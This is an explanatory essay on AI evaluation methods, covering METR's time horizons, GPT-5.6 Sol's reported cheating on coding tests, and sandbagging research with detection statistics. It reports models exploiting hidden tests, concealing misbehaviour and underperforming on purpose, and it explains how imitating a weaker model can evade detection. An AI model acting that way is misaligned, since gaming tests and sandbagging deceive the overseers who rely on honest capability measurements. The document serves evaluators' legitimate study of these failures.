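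Evaluators can learn more by giving models items they can't have memorised. For example, they can rewrite existing items, changing the details but keeping the problem the same. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* cites work by Garg and colleagues (2025), who altered benchmark items in this way and found over-fitting that had inflated the models' measured capability. A lower score on the rewritten items doesn't prove memorisation by itself, since those items may be harder or less clear. If the score doesn't drop, the model may still have recognised the original problem despite the new wording.

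Another option is to write new items or collect new issues. Dan and colleagues mention two benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, that keep adding fresh issues for this reason. New items may differ in difficulty from the old ones, but an older model can help correct for that. Suppose a new model solves 80% of the old items and 65% of the new ones, while a model whose training ended before either set of fixes was published solves 50% and 45%. The new items therefore seem slightly harder. If all the items have the same discrimination, the IRT formula implies that this difference in difficulty would lower the new model's score from 80% to about 77%. Contamination is the most likely explanation for the rest of the drop, from 77% to 65%.

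Fresh issues don't solve the grading problem, because they come with tests that developers wrote for their own fixes. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro, for example, it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's items turned out to be broken.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models, and has also called for private benchmarks. Private items are harder to memorise, but outsiders can't check them. The OpenEval paper responds to the objection that publishing item-level data will increase contamination. It argues that developers can only remove benchmark items from their training data if they know what the items are, and that evaluators could keep some items back or publish them after a delay. A delay seems a reasonable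 compromise for coding benchmarks. Aggarwal and Hu could test OpenAI's conclusion about SWE-bench Verified only because the benchmark's items and tests and the failed patches were all public.

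## GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon: how to score tasks solved by cheating

A model can pass a coding test without solving the problem, either by remembering a published fix or by exploiting a flaw in the test. In June 2026 METR, which estimates AI models' time horizons, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting such flaws so often that METR could not settle on a score. Its estimate from the same runs was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

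### Human time as a measure of difficulty

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time skilled people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

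METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. To find out how long a task takes, METR usually pays professionals to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed (the average on a logarithmic scale). It then gives the AI model six independent runs at each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

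P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(log h − log t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and k is the slope of the curve. This is the two-parameter model from item response theory, with log h in place of the trait θ and log t in place of the difficulty b. Rearranging it gives the odds of success, P/(1 − P), as

(h/t)ᵏ

If a model's curve has h = 4 hours and k = 1, its odds of success on a task of t hours are 4/t, so they are even on a four-hour task. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the model's 80% horizon is one hour. With a flatter curve (k = 0.5), the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes. A 99% horizon requires odds of 99 to 1, which on the original curve means tasks of about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks,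 and a few broken ones could distort the result.

METR bases task difficulty on how long people take, not on the models' responses, so a horizon is in hours and doesn't depend on which other models took the test. It also fits a slope for each AI model rather than for each item, so two models' curves can cross. METR originally estimated 50% horizons of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but 80% horizons of 27 and 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 was well ahead on long tasks and slightly behind on short ones.

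The time a task takes people is a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI model. In METR's example, GPT-5 has an estimated time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on each of these tasks were even, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64. Something other than length evidently makes some tasks much harder for the model than others. Repeated runs on one task are therefore much less informative than the same number of runs on different tasks. METR accounts for this in its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks and families of similar tasks, as well as runs.

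METR thinks the human times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. Leaving out failed attempts presumably shortens them, since the people who failed would have needed longer to succeed. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is very small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol did

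*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software for running agents. METR normally uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review the suspicious runs.

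METR scored the runs in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these three estimates a robust measurement. It warns in its public list of horizons that anything above 16 hours is unreliable with the current tasks, and two of the estimates are far above that. When the cheating runs are discarded, the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

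METR instead judged the model using benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on these, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

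GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not the first model with this problem. Smith's AI-generated news report, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count. The choice of rule therefore changed GPT-5.4's result by a factor of a little over two, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Each scoring rule measures something different

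If cheating counts as failure, the horizon measures the length of tasks the model will solve as their designers intended, which depends on both its ability and its willingness to follow the rules. A model that took a shortcut but could have solved the task honestly gets the same mark as one that could pass only by cheating, much as biased and careless errors lower BBQ's accuracy score equally. This is fine for many purposes. METR wanted to know whether the model could automate AI research, and faked results don't advance research, however able the researcher is.

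Even under this rule, a success means only that the submission passed an automatic check and that METR noticed no cheating. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm. So a submission can pass without cheating and still be something nobody would want to use.

If cheating counts as success, the horizon measures whether the model reaches the scored outcome by any means. Finding a hidden answer does take ability, and that ability matters to anyone worried about models getting around restrictions. But the human times are then the wrong measure of difficulty, because METR timed people who were solving the tasks, and extracting a stored answer may be no harder for a week-long task than for an hour-long one. The 270-hour figure, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*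 correctly converts to nearly seven working weeks, therefore isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can do seven weeks of programming.

If METR discards the cheating runs, the horizon measures how well the model does in the runs where it doesn't cheat. This can overstate the model's ability, because the model may cheat more often when it is stuck, and discarding those runs removes attempts it would probably have failed.

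### Why discarding runs can bias the estimate

Suppose the model's four-hour horizon and slope of 1 describe what it could do without cheating. It cheats in 10% of the runs where it could solve the task and in 40% of the runs where it couldn't. If the grader counts cheated solutions, every run with cheating passes.

On a four-hour task, the model could honestly solve 50 out of 100 runs. It cheats in 5 of those and in 20 of the other 50, which leaves 45 honest successes and 30 honest failures. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the success rate is 45/75, or 60%, even though the model could have solved only half of the runs. The same calculation for other lengths gives these success rates:

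| Human time | Could solve honestly | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating runs discarded | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 72% | 86% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 18% | 27% | 52% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 5% | 9% | 44% |
| Length at which the rate is 50% | 4 hours | 3.2 hours | 6 hours | 20 hours |

Discarding has a simple effect on the odds. If the model cheats with probability c₁ when it could solve the task and c₀ when it couldn't, discarding multiplies the odds of success by

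(1 − c₁) / (1 − c₀)

In the example this is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The horizon increases by this factor raised to the power 1/k, from 4 to 6 hours. With the flatter slope of 0.5, it would increase to 9 hours. If the two cheating rates are equal, the factor is 1 and discarding causes no bias. If the model cheats mainly to save effort on tasks it could do anyway, the factor is below 1 and the estimated horizon is too short.

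METR can't tell which of these cases applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, because nobody knows how a cheating run would have ended without the cheating. The increase from 11.3 to 71 hours doesn't show which one applies either, because discarding runs that had counted as failures would raise the estimate even if the model cheated at random. For example, if the model in the table cheated in a random 25% of runs, counting those runs as failures would give a horizon of two hours, while discarding them would give the correct horizon of four.

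Still, it seems more likely that discarding the cheating runs made the estimate too high. A model probably cheats more often on tasks it can't solve otherwise. Discarding those runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, as one would expect if the model cheated most on tasks it found hard. This isn't conclusive, because those tasks may just have been easier to exploit.

In the column that counts cheating as success, the success rate is c₀ + (1 − c₀)s, where s is the chance that the model could solve the task honestly. This is the formula for a test with guessing, with c₀ as the guessing rate. If c₀ were above 0.5, the success rate would never fall to 50%, and the model would have no 50% horizon. A logistic curve without a guessing parameter would still produce a number, but only by extrapolating far beyond the longest tasks. This may partly explain METR's estimate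 of over 270 hours.

All three estimates can also be read as estimates of the model's honest ability. Counting cheating as failure then assumes that none of the cheating runs would have succeeded honestly, and counting it as success assumes that all of them would have. If METR caught every case of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's honest horizon is between 11.3 hours and a figure above 270 hours, before allowing for sampling error. But any cheating that METR missed counts as success under every rule, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. This is a real concern because METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour.

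New runs could narrow this range. METR could close the loopholes and let the model try the same tasks again. If it then failed the tasks on which it had cheated, counting the original runs as failures would have correctly reflected its ability as well as its conduct. METR has already rewritten or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit. It could also vary the instructions, since it believes that cheating rates depend partly on prompts and task wording. If the model stopped cheating when told more clearly what was forbidden, its low score under the standard rule would partly reflect the original wording.

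Until then, counting cheating as failure seems the best rule for a headline figure, provided that METR publishes the cheating rate next to it. Two models with an 11-hour horizon may differ a lot in ability if one cheats in a third of its runs and the other never does. METR could do better still by publishing the rates of honest success, honest failure and cheating for each range of task lengths, so that readers could apply whichever rule suits their question.

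### Too few tasks that strong models fail

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would have been hard to measure even if the model had never cheated, because METR has few tasks hard enough to be informative about the strongest models. In version 1.1 of its task suite, released in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took people an estimated eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

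Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't to bracket the model's ability. If a model passes nearly everything, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, says that it's really hard to tell different levels of ability apart in this range.

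The formula for item information shows how quickly precision falls when a model's horizon is longer than most of the tasks. In a hypothetical suite, 100 tasks take people 15 minutes, 70 take two hours and 30 take twelve hours. If the slope is known in advance to be 1 and all responses are independent, the 95% interval for a model with a two-hour horizon runs from the estimate divided by 1.4 to the estimate multiplied by 1.4. For a model with a 96-hour horizon, the factor is 2.5, because the 170 shorter tasks together provide less information than the 30 longest. Adding 30 tasks that take 96 hours would reduce the factor to 1.8. Real intervals are wider because METR also has to estimate the slope and because results on similar tasks are correlated.

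METR's version 1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

With so few informative tasks, small changes can have large effects. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the trend of rising horizons. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its *regularisation*, which discourages extreme parameter values when the curve is fitted. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. These changes are small compared with an interval from 5 to 40 hours, but they came from one detail of the analysis.

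The choice of tasks also affects the estimated horizon. With version 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 model's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but METR would still have to decide how to score cheating. Even if an evaluator had unlimited tasks and could measure every success rate in the example above almost perfectly, the model would still reach 50% at 3.2, 6 or 20 hours, depending on the rule. METR applied both rules to the same GPT-5.6 Sol runs, so the difference between 11.3 hours when cheating counts as failure and 71 hours when it is discarded comes entirely from the rule. Better data wouldn't necessarily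 bring the two estimates together, even though their intervals overlap between 13 and 40 hours. More tasks would probably help the discarding rule most, because METR would have more long tasks left after removing the cheating runs, but the more precise estimate could still be biased.

Adding more tasks also wouldn't remove an error shared by the human times. If experts overestimated the length of every long task by half, the horizons of the strongest models would be too long by about half. The confidence intervals wouldn't reveal this, because every resample of the tasks would contain the same error. Finding it would be expensive, since METR would have to pay people to spend days on each task.

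### METR's later measurements

By September 2026, METR had not added GPT-5.6 Sol to its public list of horizons. The latest addition was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from May. METR's policy is to publish an estimate for a public model once it has one it can stand behind.

METR has also tried measures without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about $2,500 worth of human contributors' work, and stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

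Unlike a pass-or-fail test, this measure has no fixed ceiling, because a better model can find a larger improvement, at least until the training can't get any faster. The evaluator still has to decide which improvements are genuine. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but closer checking showed that their gains were random noise.

In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a version of the speed contest with a limited budget and a set of philosophical and other conceptual arguments for the model to assess.

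METR updated the time horizon itself in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new capability evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks should help with the lack of information at the top of the scale, provided the estimated human times are about right.

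The update also includes tasks that a program can't easily grade. In one, models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers judged them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Others interpret the gap differently, and it could partly reflect the vaguer instructions people give at work.

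Human judges can catch cheating better than a program that checks an output, because they can read a submission and reject it if it only exploits the wording of the task. The score then depends on how well the judges agree and whether they notice the cheating, so METR would need to have several people judge the same submissions independently and compare their verdicts.

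## Wrong answers from systems that could have answered correctly

When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as failures, it may have marked the model down on tasks the model could have solved honestly. An able system may also fail because the prompt is confusing, it lacks a tool it needs, the evaluator doesn't allow it enough computation, or it gives a wrong answer on purpose. In these cases, unlike in the coding tests that rejected correct patches, the answer is wrong and the scoring is right, but the wrong answer doesn't show that the system couldn't have done better.

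Mistaking a wrong answer for a lack of ability is most worrying when evaluators test for dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes, because a developer may respond to a low score by releasing the model with fewer safeguards.

### Competence and performance

Since Noam Chomsky's work in 1965, linguists and psychologists have distinguished *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. A student might perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic in the exam. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models apply the distinction almost only to successes and tend to treat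 failures as evidence that competence is missing.

They describe three ways a competent model can fail. One is that the test requires something besides the ability in question. Hu and Frank tested whether language models distinguish grammatical sentences like "Every child has studied" from ungrammatical ones like "Every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence is better often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. Answering a question about grammar takes an extra skill, which a model can lack while still following the grammar.

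A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that had to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks in mason jars, where someone needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". Given the same question, the same model favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more steps.

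A model can also answer wrongly because one process inside it interferes with another. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) can contain a general method for adding and still fail on new sums, because answers they memorised earlier in training interfere with that method.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure counts less against an ability when something else explains it better. Language models have struggled to count the letters in "strawberry", for example, but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry". The paper compares this to a limit of perception rather than of thought.

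Such explanations risk becoming excuses, since one can always imagine better conditions. A good explanation should predict what would make the failure go away. Lewis and Mitchell found that language models got worse at letter analogies (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general competence in analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool for running code. If so, models with such a tool should do much better. They also assume that counting isn't part of analogical reasoning, which is disputable.

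### When a model counts as having an ability

One philosophical account, the *conditional analysis of model abilities*, tries to make the distinction precise. On this account, a model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a procedure for picking words, under which its output reliably succeeds when it is best explained as directed at the task.

Success is therefore stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability. An evaluator can establish that a model has an ability by showing that it reliably succeeds on real attempts under one set of conditions. Establishing that the model lacks the ability would require showing that no conditions would work, and nobody can try every prompt.

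On this account, an output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when the evaluator changes something that matters for the task, and stays the same when she changes something that doesn't. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but it would still give 57 if the evaluator changed 23 to 24, so it isn't adding. The evaluator discards outputs like this one, whether right or wrong, and calculates the success rate from the rest.

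The test works well for refusals and copied answers, but a model that gives wrong answers on purpose could pass it. For example, a model might work out every sum correctly and then add one. Its output would change when the numbers changed and stay the same when the evaluator reworded the question, so the evaluator would count every wrong answer as a genuine attempt at addition. On this account, behaviour can't always settle what an output is directed at, and researchers may have to examine the model's internal computations. Discarding non-attempts can also bias the success rate, just as discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs could.

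### How much a wrong answer is worth

In the logic puzzle example, a weak system answered wrongly with probability 0.7 and an able one with probability 0.1, so a wrong answer favoured "weak" by 7 to 1. If able systems withhold the right answer half of the time, they fail with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the ratio drops to 0.7/0.55, or about 1.3 to 1.

Successes lose some of their value too, but it matters less if the question is hard enough. The table compares the ordinary puzzle with a hard one that able systems still solve 90% of the time when they try, and weak systems solve only 1% of the time:

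| How often able systems withhold the answer | Ordinary puzzle: success, in favour of "able" | Ordinary puzzle: failure, in favour of "weak" | Hard puzzle: success, in favour of "able" | Hard puzzle: failure, in favour of "weak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 7 | 90 | 9.9 |
| Half of the time | 1.5 | 1.3 | 45 | 1.8 |
| Nine times out of ten | 0.3 | 0.8 | 9 | 1.1 |

In the last row, failing the hard puzzle is almost no evidence of inability, while solving it is still strong evidence of ability. Weak systems now solve the ordinary puzzle more often than able ones, so solving it is evidence against ability.

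Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help distinguish weak systems from able ones. Suppose that half of all able systems imitate a weak system perfectly throughout the test. Any pattern of answers is then at least half as likely from an able system as from a weak one, so even the answers to a thousand questions can't favour "weak" by more than 2 to 1.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

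People who evaluate AI systems call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. *AI Sandbagging*, a 2024 paper by van der Weij and colleagues, gave an early demonstration. As *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes it, the system prompt told a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly under other instructions. This is evidence that models can underperform selectively when told to, but not that they would do so unprompted.

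*Lessons from a Chimp* also describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without the deployment condition, and its written reasoning explicitly mentioned the need to underperform. The researchers had not asked for wrong answers, but their instructions supplied both the goal and a reason to fail.

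A model that underperforms only in tests must be able to tell tests from ordinary use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

That large increase doesn't show that the model underperformed. Most students try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers artificially raised or lowered models' awareness of being tested. This changed the models' safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, which makes safety test results too optimistic but needn't lower ability scores.

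What a model writes about being tested is also an imperfect measure of its awareness of the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that their internal representation of being tested, their written mentions of it and its effect on their behaviour do not always occur together. To find out whether awareness lowers scores, an evaluator would have to give the model the same questions with and without signs of a test and compare the scores.

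Asking the model doesn't help much. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary models eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three of them, for instance by affirming that its developers had trained it to underperform on certain evaluations, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B falsely confessed on six. Three other models made no false confessions.

### When wrong answers are evidence of knowledge

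Psychologists face a similar problem with people who claim compensation for memory loss. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which a person looks at 50 drawings and then has to pick each one out from a pair. Someone who remembers nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. Guessing produces a score of 15 or less about 0.3% of the time, so a person who scores 15 has probably recognised many of the drawings and avoided them. Someone who recognises every drawing and picks the wrong picture 70% of the time is about 61 times as likely to score exactly 15 as someone who guesses.

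Most people who feign aren't caught this way. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) point out in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that a substantial proportion of them deliberately answer at random, so they score at chance level, like people with a real impairment. The memory test therefore also uses a much higher cut-off. It looks hard, but people with real memory problems can usually do it, so someone who scores 45 or less may be exaggerating.

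A cut-off like this requires data on how genuine patients score. *Assessment of feigned cognitive impairment in severe traumatic brain injury patients* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2016), for example, compared healthy volunteers told to feign impairment with patients who had severe brain injuries and answered honestly. Evaluators of a new AI model have no such comparison group, although older, weaker models can partly serve as one. Interpreting a score also requires knowing how common feigning is. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* cites a study in which up to 44.6% of insurance claimants had abnormal scores on tests of effort. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI models, so even a good test would leave the probability of sandbagging quite uncertain.

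Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the below-chance test on three small language models. He told them to deliberately underperform on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 500 in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so random guessing would get 10% right. None of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored below that, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse because it favoured options in the middle of the list, regardless of their content.

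The questions themselves might have caused this, so Cacioli repeated the experiment with the options rotated. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B still chose option E about half the time. It got 72% right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it answered normally. His planned check of individual questions was inconclusive, because the model kept the same letter after rotation on only 37% of them. But each letter's overall share barely changed, which is good evidence that position mattered more than content.

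The two models that ignored the instruction to underperform were able to avoid correct answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely option, both scored well below chance in most subjects, and one got only 2.4% right in economics. Apparently, the instruction to underperform didn't lead them to do this. Stronger models may respond differently, and a model that sandbags without explicit instructions may do so in another way.

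The below-chance test is also weaker when questions have more options. A guesser choosing between two options gets ten questions in a row wrong about 0.1% of the time, but with ten options it takes 66 wrong answers in a row to be equally unlikely. If a task requires a free answer, a guesser scores about zero, so no score can be meaningfully below chance.

Looking at the letters would have exposed Llama-3-8B much sooner than looking at its score.

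### Person-fit statistics

An evaluator who has only right and wrong marks can still check whether they form a plausible pattern. An able person who pretends to be weak may forget which questions are supposed to be easy. *Person-fit statistics* measure how improbable a test-taker's pattern of responses is, given their estimated level of the trait being tested. Educational testers use them to look for fraud, among other things, and survey researchers use them to look for careless answers.

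One of the most popular, according to *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), is called l_z. It starts from the log-likelihood of the whole pattern under an IRT model:

L = Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)]

The analyst then subtracts the value of L that she would expect from a test-taker at that trait level, and divides by the standard deviation:

l_z = (L − expected L) / (standard deviation of L)

A value well below zero means that the pattern is surprising. Suppose that a test has six items with discriminations of 1 and difficulties from −2.5 to 2.5, in steps of 1. Four test-takers each get three items right, so the Rasch model gives each of them the same estimate, θ = 0:

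| Responses, from the easiest item to the hardest | Probability of this pattern | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong | 22% | 1.0 |
| Right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong | 8% | 0.2 |
| Wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right | 0.15% | −2.9 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right, right | 0.003% | −6.0 |

The last two test-takers deserve a closer look, but they may not have failed items on purpose. Someone may fail easy items and pass hard ones because of a gap in their knowledge, a lucky guess, a wrong answer key or a leaked solution. Language models also often fail questions that people find easy, so an evaluator who ranks difficulty by human results could wrongly flag many honest models.

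The statistic can also miss sandbagging. A model that answers the easy questions correctly and gets all the hard ones wrong has an l_z of 1.0, the most ordinary value in the table. A model that imitates a weaker one well enough will also look normal, because its answers follow the same pattern as a weak model's.

Patterns that are too regular are common, so checking for them as well would flag many people. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) calculated a statistic called *infit*, which is about 1 for a typical pattern and lower for an unusually predictable one. On a scale of computer skills, a cut-off at 0.70 would flag 38% of the human records and 43% of those generated by language models.

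Choosing a cut-off for l_z is also difficult. Snijders showed in 2001 that the statistic does not follow a standard normal distribution when the test-taker's ability is itself an estimate, which in practice it nearly always is. Many users have nevertheless based their cut-offs on that distribution, in which 5% of values fall below −1.64. Corrections exist, but they address only the rate of false alarms under the IRT model, not the cause of an odd pattern.

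### Trying to make the system succeed

The most direct way to find out whether a system could have done better is to try to get a better answer from it, which evaluators call *elicitation*. They can reword the prompt, include solved examples, provide tools or allow more computation. If the score rises and the change didn't give away any answers, the test conditions caused at least part of the original failure.

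Matching the conditions also matters when comparing language models with people. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave language models a few examples in the prompt, they did at least as well as the people.

If prompting fails, evaluators can train the model further on the task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well such methods detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a particular cue, which the researchers could use to verify that the models still had the ability. The other three were normal, though two had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team had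 to work out which models were which.

At first this team could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, but not train them. It classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three normal models and missed one of the two that underperformed, which had learned to imitate a weaker model. It would have done better by calling every model normal. (To win, the team had to state its suspicions with high confidence, so it probably overstated them.)

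Prompting misled the team because normal models also improved, sometimes by more than an underperforming one, and different models improved with different prompts. Even prompts with no obvious connection to the task could raise a score. The team also found one normal model's weak results suspicious because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. It was a copy of a small model, padded to look larger.

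Measures of the models' internal activity were more promising. They pointed to the imitating model, but some of the odd habits also triggered them, so the team didn't rely on them.

Training worked better, with the team repeatedly training a model on one correct solution to a test task and measuring how much its score on the test rose. This exposed the imitating model and reduced the team's suspicion of one normal model, which gave two correct classifications out of five. The team ran out of time to train the other underperforming model on the test where it held back. Taylor and colleagues did this afterwards and also found a large improvement.

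Training can also teach a model something new, so a rise in its score doesn't prove that it had been holding back. One normal model gained 10 points on a test of graduate-level science. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. When Taylor and colleagues trained the underperforming model afterwards, its score rose by about 35 points, although the cue that unlocked its full performance had raised it by only 13. Attributing the whole gain to sandbagging would overestimate the sandbagging nearly threefold.

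An evaluator could separate hidden ability from new learning by giving the same training to models that she has good reason to think aren't holding back, and comparing the gains. Several such models would be better than one, since normal models vary so much. She should also test on questions that the demonstration doesn't directly help to solve, which would have ruled out the noughts and crosses result.

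A score that stays low after training is better evidence of inability than the original wrong answers were, but it isn't proof. In the institute's study, training on one kind of task didn't reliably restore performance on another, so an evaluator can miss a model that holds back only on certain tasks if she trains it on different ones. Taylor and colleagues also warn that performance may be easier to restore in their models, which learned to underperform without a cue, than in a model that sandbags as a result of its own reasoning and resists the training. An evaluator who reports that a model can't do something should therefore also report which prompts, tools and training she tried.

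## Personality questionnaires and human exams given to language models

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's scores on school and professional exams with those of human candidates, and researchers have given many models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure personality. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares testing models this way to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead.

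A language model's score on a human test can mean something different from the same score for a person, even when the testing conditions are ideal and the model doesn't deliberately underperform. The test's designers validated it on people, which doesn't establish that its items measure the same trait in a model. Psychometricians have a precise way to frame this question.

### When an item works the same way in two groups

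Let X be the response to an item, θ the trait and g the group that the test-taker belongs to, here people or models. The item has *measurement invariance* if

P(X = x | θ, g) = P(X = x | θ)

for every response, trait level and group. In words, once you know how much of the trait test-takers have, knowing whether they are people or models doesn't help you predict their responses. The general definition comes from William Meredith (1993). An item that violates it shows *differential item functioning*.

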